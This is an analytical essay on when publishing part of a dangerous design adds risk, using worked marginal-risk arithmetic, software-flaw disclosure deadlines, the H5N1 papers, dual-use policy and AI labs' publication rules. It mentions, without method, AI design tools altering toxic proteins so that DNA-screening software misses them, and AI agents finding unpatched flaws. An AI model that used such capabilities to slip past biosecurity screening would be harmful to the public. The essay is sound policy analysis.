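AI assistants make premise 2 of the capable-implementer argument more accurate, because more of the people who can use the published part of a design can now find the rest. This strengthens the case that leaving out details is futile, but not that publication is harmless.

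In AI research, agents seem to be improving faster at completing designs than at coming up with them. If so, the group that can build from a description is growing, and a publication that reveals a new idea helps more people than it would have a few years ago. The effect is less clear in cryptography, because agents there can also find new ideas, so some readers could manage without the publication.

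In laboratory work, lack of skill still seems to stop most novices, but the best evidence is a small number of successes with now-outdated models. A publisher who relies on that lack of skill, or on missing code, to prevent others from building the system can give the draft to a current AI agent and see which gaps it fills, though stronger models may later fill the rest.

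## How much risk does publishing part of a design add?

The marginal risk of a publication is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. An estimate has to cover everyone who might try to build the design, not just the most capable.

### Adding up the groups

One way to make the estimate is to sort possible builders into groups by ability and multiply three numbers for each group:

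- the attempts its members will make;
- the change that publication makes to each attempt's chance of success;
- the harm that a success would do.

The sum over all the groups is the extra harm from attackers. Publication may also help defenders, so the full formula is:

marginal risk = sum over groups of (attempts × change in chance of success × harm) − harm that publication helps defenders prevent

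Suppose experts, amateurs and the group between them are all interested in a dangerous design, and that every success does the same harm.

| Group | Attempts | Chance of success without publication | Chance of success with publication | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 80% | 82% | 0.2 |
| Middle group | 200 | 1% | 4% | 6 |
| Amateurs | 5,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Publication increases expected successes least among experts, who hardly needed it, and amateurs, who can't use it. The capable-implementer argument is correct about these two groups, but most of the increase comes from others. Experts account for eight of the ten successes expected without publication, but only about 3% of the increase.

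The result depends on some of the invented numbers more than others. If publication gave each amateur attempt even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the amateurs would add five successes, almost as many as the middle group. A publisher should therefore dismiss a very large group only if each attempt is sure to have practically no chance of success. The experts would matter as much as the middle group only if each expert success did 30 times as much harm as a success by the middle group.

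Publication can also change the number of attempts. If the news led another 100 people in the middle group to try, that group would have 12 successes instead of 2. Some of those people might otherwise have attacked in another way, in which case only the difference in harm between the two attacks counts.

Nobody has good figures for most real cases. The number of attempts is especially hard to estimate, because people who try to build weapons rarely disclose it. The change in the chance of success is easier to study, at least with harmless substitutes. Researchers could give a partial design to half of a group of builders and compare the two halves, as Hong and colleagues did with language models in the laboratory, though even their trial was too small to give a clear answer. An estimate of marginal risk should usually be a wide range, but working it out shows which assumption the answer depends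 on.

### Which part the publication supplies

How much publication changes the chance of success depends on which part of the design is published. Suppose a project has four parts. Of the people who attempt it, half could solve the first part unaided, half the second, a fifth the third and a tenth the fourth, so the fourth part is the bottleneck.

If the ability to solve each part is independent of the ability to solve the others, only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5% of builders can complete the project. If a single ability governs all four parts, anyone who can solve the hardest part can also solve the rest, so 10% of builders can complete it.

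| What the publisher releases | Success if the abilities are independent | Success if one ability governs all four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 10% |
| One of the two easy parts | 1% | 10% |
| The third part | 2.5% | 10% |
| The bottleneck part | 5% | 20% |
| Everything except the bottleneck part | 10% | 10% |

The capable-implementer argument thus rests on the assumption that abilities are correlated, so that people who can handle the published part can also handle the missing one, as in the right-hand column. In that column, publishing an easy part adds no successful builders, because everyone who can finish the project could already solve that part. If the abilities are independent, the same publication doubles their number.

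The argument fails for the bottleneck part in either column. Even when a single ability determines who can solve each part, publishing the bottleneck doubles the success rate, because people who can solve all the other parts no longer need to be in the top tenth.

A cautious publisher might release the three easier parts of a design and withhold the hardest. This adds no risk if builders' abilities on the different parts are perfectly correlated, but it raises their success rate twentyfold if those abilities are independent. Withholding the hardest part is still much safer than publishing everything, but releasing the others can add risk.

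*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) mentions a case that resembles the release of a bottleneck part. A chemist in the Aum Shinrikyo cult reportedly worked out how to make a nerve agent only after he found the formula for one of its ingredients in a chemistry magazine. He evidently had the skill to do the rest. This is a single second-hand report, but it conflicts with the capable-implementer argument, which implies that a competent builder would not be stuck until a publication supplied the missing part.

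Real abilities are probably partly correlated. A good programmer is more likely than average to be good at statistics, but it is much less clear that they are more likely to be good at growing cells. The correlation should therefore be higher when all the parts belong to one field, and it matters less to a team that can hire a specialist for each part.

### How small disclosures add up

Suppose that four research groups each publish one part of this project, starting with the easiest. If the abilities are independent, the success rate rises from 0.5% to 1%, 2%, 10% and then 100%. In reality, builders would still need materials, money and practical skill. The first group can truthfully say that its paper added half a percentage point, while the last group's paper added 90 points.

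The earlier groups share the blame with the last one. If the first group had kept its part secret, the other three papers would have raised the success rate to only 50%, so the first paper eventually added 50 percentage points. Its effect looked small when it was published because the other obstacles were still in place.

The pattern is even more misleading if a single ability determines success on all four parts. The first three papers then add nothing to the success rate, and the fourth raises it from 10% to 100%. A reviewer who judged each paper by its immediate effect would readily approve the first three, and the whole increase would then depend on whether the fourth was published.

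Shevlane and Dafoe recommend assessing a line of research by the methods it is likely to lead to, rather than assessing each paper separately. When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, some critics objected that the model's text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda. Later models soon began to remove that limitation by letting users specify details such as an article's title. Research on image generation likewise turned out to help people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

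Almost any result in AI or biology might eventually contribute to something harmful, so a reviewer who uses this approach and counts every possible later development could justify suppressing most of science. The calculation is more useful when only a few parts are missing and people can name them. A reviewer can then ask how many builders need only this piece.

### When somebody else might publish

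Publishing a dangerous result adds risk even if, as researchers often say in their defense, another group would probably have published it anyway. Suppose five groups hold the same result and each has a 20% chance of publishing it. If one group withholds it, the chance that at least one of the other four publishes is 59%. If that group publishes instead, the chance rises to 100%, so the group is responsible for 41% of the expected harm.

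The excuse is even weaker as a general rule, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to choose a policy for the whole field. The 59% is partly a prediction about how many other people will accept the same excuse. *EAs forgot what “marginal” means*, a forum post, makes a related complaint about people in the effective altruism movement who call some future inevitable and then measure their own choices against it. The post calls this speculation because that future hasn't happened yet.

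Withholding a result by agreement is hard because a single group that thinks it is harmless can publish it, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If another group has already published the same design in full, withholding a second copy achieves little.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar excuse in a legal example. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could say that its own carelessness made no difference, because the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. If they accepted the excuse from each company, nobody would be responsible for a death that the companies caused together.

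### What it costs to bring a design forward

Publishing first adds risk even if somebody else is certain to publish later, because attackers get the design sooner. The simplest estimate multiplies the extra harm per year by how many years sooner they get it. If the 6.2 extra successes in the first example were an annual figure, publishing four months early would add about two.

The real cost depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Suppose a rival will publish in four months.

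- **A defence will be ready in six months whatever happens.** Publishing now leaves people exposed for six months instead of two, which triples the exposure.
- **Defenders will start work only when a publication alerts them, and will then need six months.** People are exposed for six months in either case, so publishing early moves the danger forward without lengthening it.
- **No defence is possible.** Publishing now adds four months of exposure, and the danger then continues as it would have done anyway.

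Publishing an attack sooner is therefore most harmful when a defence is already on its way. Many organisations were already moving to safer systems when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026. If a rival would have published the attack only after those organisations had finished moving, publishing it earlier would have caused all of the harm.

A delay of a few months can also matter with AI models. While open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws. If a company immediately released the weights of a model that was better at hacking than any before it, defenders would lose that time.

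Early publication may also increase the total number of attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure sped up the spread of attacks and raised the risk of a first attack. Attacks also reached a larger share of the possible targets. The study was not an experiment, so the two sets of flaws may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that full disclosure only makes the same number of attacks happen earlier.

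### What defenders gain

The last term in the formula can outweigh all the others. In the first example, publication raised the expected number of successful attacks from 10 to 16.2. If publication also helped defenders stop 38% of those attacks, the number would fall back to about 10, and if it helped them stop a larger share, it would make people safer.

Experts in different fields have very different expectations about how much risk disclosure adds. Computer security specialists say "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) reconciles the two slogans by asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and defenders.

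| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Each cell is named after the setting Swire thinks is typical of it. Open-source programmers publish their code because they expect outsiders to find and fix its flaws, and they expect attackers to learn little they could not discover anyway. An army keeps the position of its defences secret because the enemy would learn a lot from it, while its own soldiers already know it or can get orders. The hardest decisions are in the information-sharing cell, where publishing helps both attackers and defenders.

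Swire thinks much of the difference comes from how often attackers can try. A hidden trap works well against an enemy who walks into it once, but badly against someone who can easily probe it thousands of times and learn from each attempt, as hackers can with a firewall or a widely sold program. The same reasoning applies to a partial design whose readers can easily test their guesses.

Swire also expects disclosure to help more when the defenders are many strangers whom nobody can give orders to or contact privately, such as millions of people who use the same program.

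Publishing a dangerous design often helps defenders much less than publishing a software flaw does. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, does not help anyone build a better bunker, though defenders would benefit from basic facts such as the size of the explosion. A publisher can sometimes give defenders most of what they need by describing what a weapon can do, without explaining how to make it.

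Shapiro and Siegel examine a similar question about when a government should release information that terrorists might use. They think officials too often consider only how the information could help terrorists. In their mathematical model, a government and a terrorist group search for weaknesses at the same time. The government repairs the ones it finds, and the terrorists eventually attack the best target they have found. Releasing general information, such as technical data about a network, speeds up both searches. Waiting puts the terrorists at a disadvantage because the government repairs more of the weaknesses as time passes.

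The best policy depends mainly on who is better at searching for weaknesses. If the government and the society around it find and fix weaknesses much faster than the terrorists find them, releasing information can make a long search pointless for the terrorists, so they attack sooner and usually hit less valuable targets. If the terrorists search much better, any release is harmful. Shapiro and Siegel consider this second case highly unlikely.

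Published performance figures helped researchers find a weakness in an American system that checked visitors' fingerprints against those of known terrorists. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used the figures, which were on a government website, to show that a terrorist could defeat the system by making his fingerprints harder to read. They also found that asking people with poor prints to present more fingers would largely solve the problem, and the government began adopting a version of this. Terrorists could have used the same figures before the change, but the system's managers had never considered this way of evading it, so they would not have known to send the figures privately to the right experts.

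The case supports releasing information when an outsider may find both the weakness and a cheap remedy. Once officials know about a particular weakness, they can usually tell its owner privately. Shapiro and Siegel recommend publishing such a weakness mainly when terrorists probably know about it already, or when publicity would greatly help the defence. Publicity can help because private companies may neglect a danger that would mostly harm other people. American power companies, for instance, became serious about stockpiling spare parts for vulnerable equipment only after many articles drew attention to the problem.

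The model treats government and society as a single defender who wants the best for everyone, but real officials may withhold useful information because they fear blame if an attack follows. The conclusion also depends on terrorists being poor researchers. Shapiro and Siegel suggest judging a group's research ability by its size and whether it has a safe place to work, since small underground cells have usually had little research capacity. AI assistants may make that rule less reliable by giving a small cell some of the analytical help that once required a larger organisation. They also help defenders, so it is unclear which side gains more.

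### The marginal-risk test for open AI models

The debate over open-weight AI models has made marginal risk a common term in AI policy. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extra risk from open models compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing any particular misuse:

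1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. For example, researchers had shown that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but not that it added anything to what an internet search would find. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the studies did not demonstrate an increase in risk on their own, not that the studies were wrong.

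They applied the test to two cases and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Image-editing software could already produce such pictures, but open models made them much easier for non-experts to create. These models could also run on an ordinary laptop and had already caused documented harm.

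The main strength of the test, as these two cases show, is that it forces people to be specific. "Open models are dangerous" and "it's all on the internet anyway" are both too general to be useful. But the results go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues reached their verdict on software flaws in early 2024, when they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models in this way. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Open models are now only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a developer would have to repeat the analysis.

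They also acknowledged that the test does not weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits or account for the downsides of keeping it closed, and that it can't assess dangers nobody has thought of.

### Compared with what?

Any estimate of marginal risk needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports results from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. On questions about biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. It added almost nothing compared with those models, but it may have added a good deal compared with a world without language models, since the best models came within five points of estimated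 expert performance.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that developers do not consistently say which comparison they are making. If each new model must only be not much worse than the riskiest one already available, every release can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem. For example, ten successive releases that each raise the risk by 10% will multiply it by about 2.6.

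The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can pass a marginal risk test by taking smaller steps, and that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering other people. A laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable because a second laboratory is equally careless.

Even when there are only three leading developers, one of them can add less than a tenth of the total risk, as a reader of the post showed with an example. Suppose each of the three has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of having failed to make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.3%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds 2.9 percentage points. The original claim in the post was that with three to ten leading developers, each must account for at least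 a tenth of the total risk.

The reader's arithmetic is right, and the author accepted the correction. But the calculation also shows how misleading the test can be. Each of the three developers could do the same calculation and report a marginal risk of 2.9 points. Their figures would total less than nine points, although together they had created a risk of 89 points. The companies in the asbestos example could make the same mistake. When the individual risks are small and independent, though, the separate figures add up to almost the correct total.

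AI companies have written this kind of comparison into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published such policies referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. OpenAI's policy required the company to announce any such change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and establish that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

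Meta's policy treated a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this test would exempt two equally dangerous models, because either could replace the other.

The companies' reasoning is partly sound, because strict safeguards on one model do little to stop an attacker who can easily use another. But Williams and colleagues point out that attackers might not know about the riskier model, might find it hard to switch, or might do more damage by using both. Harm from accidents also grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. And companies can't easily check how capable or well protected a rival's model is, so they may relax their own safeguards based on a wrong estimate.

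Policymakers and industry bodies have not settled on a common baseline. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when deciding how securely to guard their own, but Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, treats heightened marginal risk as one sign that a danger belongs in a company's safety framework, but has also warned that companies' use of the concept could lead to "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with most mature safety-critical industries, which judge new systems against a stable baseline.

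Developers could reduce the problem by reporting two comparisons. The first, with the models already available, estimates what withholding the new model would achieve. The second, with a fixed date such as the start of 2023, indicates how far the total risk has risen and whether defences have kept up. A company may reasonably decide from the first that withholding only its own model would do little good, and still conclude from the second that all the companies need to slow down or strengthen their safeguards together.

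Developers of open-weight models have an additional reason for caution, because they cannot take a release back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese AI developer Z.AI, recommends that they set lower warning thresholds than developers of closed models do. A closed model's developer can add safeguards or block a user after finding a problem, whereas anyone who has downloaded open weights can remove the safeguards and pass the altered copy on. A developer who is unsure about the marginal risk can keep the weights closed for now and still release them later.

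## How do institutions decide what to publish?

Institutions rarely have good enough data to calculate how much risk each publication adds, so most follow standing rules about who decides and what can stay secret. These rules differ widely. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser normally publishes it within a few months, whereas American law treats a new idea for a nuclear weapon as secret from the moment anyone has it.

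### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

The usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker before publishing it. The finder decides when to publish, and the maker decides how to repair the flaw.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, long gave the software's makers 90 days to release a fix. If they met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days for users to install the fix and then published the technical details. If they missed it, the team usually published anyway, though it allowed up to 14 extra days when a fix was nearly ready.

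Google Project Zero (2019) explains that for over a decade its researchers had let makers choose when a flaw would be made public. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. With deadlines, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws on time by July 2025. The comparison is not controlled, and the team admits that some makers prioritized its reports over others without deadlines. Still, it suggests that makers who control the publication date have too little reason to hurry.

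The other 95 flaws became public before users had a fix. Project Zero defends this with a version of the capable-implementer argument. A real attack usually combines several flaws, and a report typically describes only one. The team reasons that anyone able to build the rest of the attack could usually have built a similar one without the report, using flaws they found themselves or other recently published ones.

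This argument is better than the usual one because it covers devising an attack as well as completing one. The team also found that attackers reused flaws published without a fix about as often as flaws published after a fix. However, the argument depends on the remaining work being difficult, and AI has since made much of it easier.

Coordinated disclosure works best when someone can fix the flaw and get the fix to users quickly. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design. Babbush and colleagues note that finders often postpone publication when a flaw is this hard to fix.

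Sometimes nobody can fix the weakness that a technique exploits. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, points out that a realistic fake video exploits human eyesight, not a software flaw. A researcher who discovers how to make one could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that work, and asking around for the right people reveals that the technique exists.

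### Why security specialists favour openness

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the case for openness to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. The paper accepts that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but argues that people who rely on secrecy feel safer than they are and lose the help of outsiders who would have found their mistakes.

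In 2008, the company NXP asked a Dutch court to stop researchers at Radboud University from publishing an article about a chip used in hundreds of millions of travel and entry cards. NXP had kept the chip's cipher secret, but the researchers had worked out how the chip functioned and found that its protection was weak. They had warned the company and the government months before they planned to publish. The judge refused to block the article, reasoning that any damage would come from the sale of a faulty chip and not from an article about its faults.

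Hall and colleagues cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier's observation that publishing a program's code improves security only if people look for flaws in it and the developers fix them. The historical evidence on openness is also mostly about defences, such as ciphers. A good cipher should withstand attackers who know exactly how it works, so publishing its design is a fair test of it. Publishing a pathogen's design is not a comparable test, because scientists' criticism of the paper does not strengthen people's immune systems.

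### How AI is shortening the deadlines

In November 2026 Project Zero announced that it would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix existed. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw independently. AI also lets them work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the team saw little point in withholding the details for 30 days after a fix.

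Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic also reported that people were rediscovering flaws more often, but neither organisation gave a figure.

The two policies differ in important ways:

- **After a fix.** Anthropic will still wait 30 days before it shares full technical details, while Project Zero has abolished its extra wait.
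- **Severity.** Project Zero uses one deadline for everything it reports, because a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives makers less time for the worst flaws. That puts more pressure on them to fix the most harmful problems, but also means that those flaws become public soonest if a maker is late.
- **Slow repairs.** Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards. Project Zero has removed most of its special cases, though it still expects to make rare exceptions for hardware.

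Makers warned Google that suddenly shortening the period would expose users while companies were still improving their repair systems. They also feared that staff would fix flaws that had deadlines before more dangerous flaws that didn't, or would stop trying to meet deadlines they thought impossible. Google is therefore shortening the period in stages.

AI can reduce the risk added by publishing a flaw, because it makes attackers more likely to find the flaw anyway. It can also increase that risk by helping more people turn a published flaw into a working attack. Shorter disclosure deadlines make sense if the first effect is larger or if makers repair flaws much faster in response, but it is too early to know whether makers will do so.

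Even disclosing only that a flaw exists has become riskier. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero began naming the maker and the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. The team thought attackers would learn little from this, since all complex software has flaws. A year later, Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted a programmer whose AI agents had found an unpatched flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". A product's name reveals less than that, but attackers can still use it to choose which software their agents search.

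Organisations also disagree about who else should hear about a flaw early. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI, which lets a program's maintainers decide who learns first. Project Zero by default refuses to tell third parties, even if the flaw affects them, because early sharing has led to leaks and slower repairs.

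### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which are used as stand-ins for people in flu research. The groups wanted to know whether the natural virus might acquire the same ability.

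The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only advise, whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish the H5N1 papers. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that board members spent five and a half weeks on the question, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls. In November 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) attributes this recommendation to fears of bioterrorism and accidental release.

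Under the plan, selected scientists would still receive the full papers. Nobody had worked out who would choose the scientists, who would hold the details, or what would happen to someone who passed the details on. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough because the national and international laws were too complex. American export controls, for example, exempt published research but can apply to details shared only with selected foreigners. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper to an American journal.

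The public health officials who most needed the information were scattered across the countries where the virus was circulating, so a list of recipients short enough to keep the information secret would probably have left many of them out.

On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its recommendation. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, explained that the board had considered clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security information. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication.

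Both papers appeared by the end of June. The effect of the new evidence is hard to judge, because by March the board could no longer recommend its preferred compromise, and any member who still had doubts had to choose between letting everyone read the details and letting nobody read them.

The review also came late, after the scientists had finished the work and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. A board that meets at that stage can no longer keep people from learning that the result exists, and it has little time to prepare a more careful answer than yes or no.

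### American policy on dual-use research

The US government adopted its first general policy on dual-use research in the same week that the board met. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) established regular reviews of federally funded work on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Later policies widened the rules, and the latest, from 20 July 2026, replaced a 2024 policy, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the government's office for health emergencies.

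The new policy concentrates on whether research should happen at all. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. It also bans funding for life-sciences research in countries that the government considers a security concern. For research that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function work, the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires several checks:

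1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal might meet the definition.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps to assess the risks and benefits and to write a safety plan.
3. A single national review body, independent of the funding agencies, recommends whether to fund the work, normally within 90 days.

The national body may also check up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work raises no such concern. A scientist who fails to report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

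The policy leaves publication mostly to authors and journals. Authors must describe the precautions they took if a journal asks, and the policy suggests that editors consider a stricter review than usual. Controlling research at the funding stage makes sense because it can prevent a dangerous design from being made at all, but it does not help much with a dangerous result that nobody expected. The ban also does not cover private funding or most work done purely on a computer, which can also produce a partial design for a dangerous organism.

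Microbiologists object that the policy covers too much. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, their professional society in the US warns that stopping some of this research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous work remains in force until they issue it and set up the review body, so nobody can yet judge how well the system works.

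### Tiered access to a DNA-screening study

Restricted sharing worked better in a later case. Companies that make DNA for customers use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Microsoft researchers led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz found that AI design tools could alter known toxic proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them.

The researchers first treated this as a software flaw. They privately warned screening companies, government officials and biosecurity specialists, then spent about ten months helping develop and distribute a fix. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The article appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

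The repair did not make all the details harmless, so the team chose tiered access, publishing a summary openly and giving the details only to vetted people. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the data and code. Applicants must show who they are, where they work and why they need the material, and the most sensitive files require the strictest checks. Microsoft provided money to keep the system running. Files can be released more widely if they become less dangerous.

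This settled who would hold the details, who would choose the readers and who would pay, the questions over which the bird flu plan had failed. The Microsoft team also had two years to prepare, and the people who most needed the details were a fairly small group of screening specialists. Tiered access would be harder to arrange for a result that thousands of hospitals needed at once.

The system is too new for anyone to know how well it prevents leaks. It also makes criticism harder, since a sceptical scientist must ask permission to see the evidence. Having an independent organisation decide who gets access is an important protection, because a company that vetted its own readers could turn its critics away.

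### Nuclear secrets and the Smyth Report

Under American law since 1946, information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce their materials has been secret unless the government declassifies it. People call such information "born secret" because nobody has to classify it, even if it comes from someone with no connection to the government. Critics doubt the rule is constitutional, and the *Progressive* case did not settle the question.

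A year before the law passed, the government had to decide how much to reveal about the bombs it had just dropped on Japan. General Groves had asked Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write an official account of the project, and the government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the attack on Nagasaki. The Smyth Report gave citizens the basic facts for a debate about atomic energy. The project's scientists could also use it to see what they were allowed to discuss in public, since everything not in it remained secret.

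Smyth and Richard Tolman, the physicist who reviewed the text for Groves, used written criteria. They could include information that helped readers understand the project if it also met a condition such as one of these:

- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- Competent scientists could deduce it from existing knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded.
- A group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

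These criteria specify a number of people, a level of skill and a length of time, all of which the witnesses in *Brandstadter* left out. The test is whether the scientists could find the information themselves, not whether they could complete a design that someone had given them. The criteria also account for the fact that the explosions had already revealed some information.

These criteria apply to each fact separately, which is their weakness. Twenty facts could each pass the last test and together save a rival team as much as twenty years of work. The criteria also don't account for the value of a reliable overview that shows which facts matter. Judge Warren worried that Morland's article provided such an overview.

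The Smyth Report, the official American account of the atomic bomb project, covered much of the physics but little of the chemistry and metallurgy, and it left out how the plutonium bomb worked. The Soviet Union quickly printed a large Russian edition for its own scientists. How much this helped them is hard to estimate, because they also had a much more detailed account from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Between the first printing and the commercial edition, the Americans removed a passage about a problem with their reactors. Soviet translators reportedly noticed the change and restored the passage, so the deletion may have drawn attention to the problem.

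### Publication policies for AI research

AI organisations mostly decide for themselves what research to publish. In 2018 MIRI adopted one of the strictest policies, keeping its research secret by default. In late 2020 it reported that its main line of unpublished research had largely failed. Outsiders can't tell whether criticism would have helped, because they never saw most of the work.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) assigns projects to three levels of secrecy. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, only particular groups, such as the company's staff, may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Each secret or private project has a document that lists who knows about it. A coordinator, initially the company's head, Connor Leahy, has access to everything and settles doubtful cases.

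The company restricts secrets even among its own staff because a large group is bad at keeping them. If 30 people are each 95% reliable, the chance that they all keep the company's secrets is 21%. That chance rises to 74% if each is 99% reliable and falls to 4% if each is 90% reliable. To reach a 90% chance, each would have to be about 99.7% reliable. Telling only five people helps much more than asking everyone to be careful, because five people who are each 95% reliable have a 77% chance of keeping a secret. These figures assume that people leak independently, which is not quite right if they work together and copy one another's habits.

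Conjecture also makes it easier to hide a project than to publish it. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Making a private project public requires the agreement of everyone on it and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues justify this kind of bias in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* on the grounds that an organisation can publish a secret later but can't take a publication back. However, defenders cannot recover the time they lose while an organisation waits.

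The Partnership on AI prefers to make researchers think about harm earlier. In 2021 it published six recommendations:

| Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Report more about how they did the work; make discussion of its possible consequences normal |
| Research leaders | Review possible harms earlier in a project; praise staff who identify them |
| Conferences and journals | Make attention to consequences part of peer review; review high-risk papers separately |

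The Partnership also describes ways to publish gradually. A group can release weaker versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or announce a release date so that others can prepare. It can also wait for a particular event, such as a rival coming close to the same result. The Partnership warns that a group may misjudge which parts are safe to release, and that a student may then rebuild the system from them.

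Scientists who keep a result secret may lose the credit for it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI companies store secret findings in a private archive that records the date, so that researchers can later prove they were first. They also recommend that members of the safety and security teams sit on a board that reviews risky publications.

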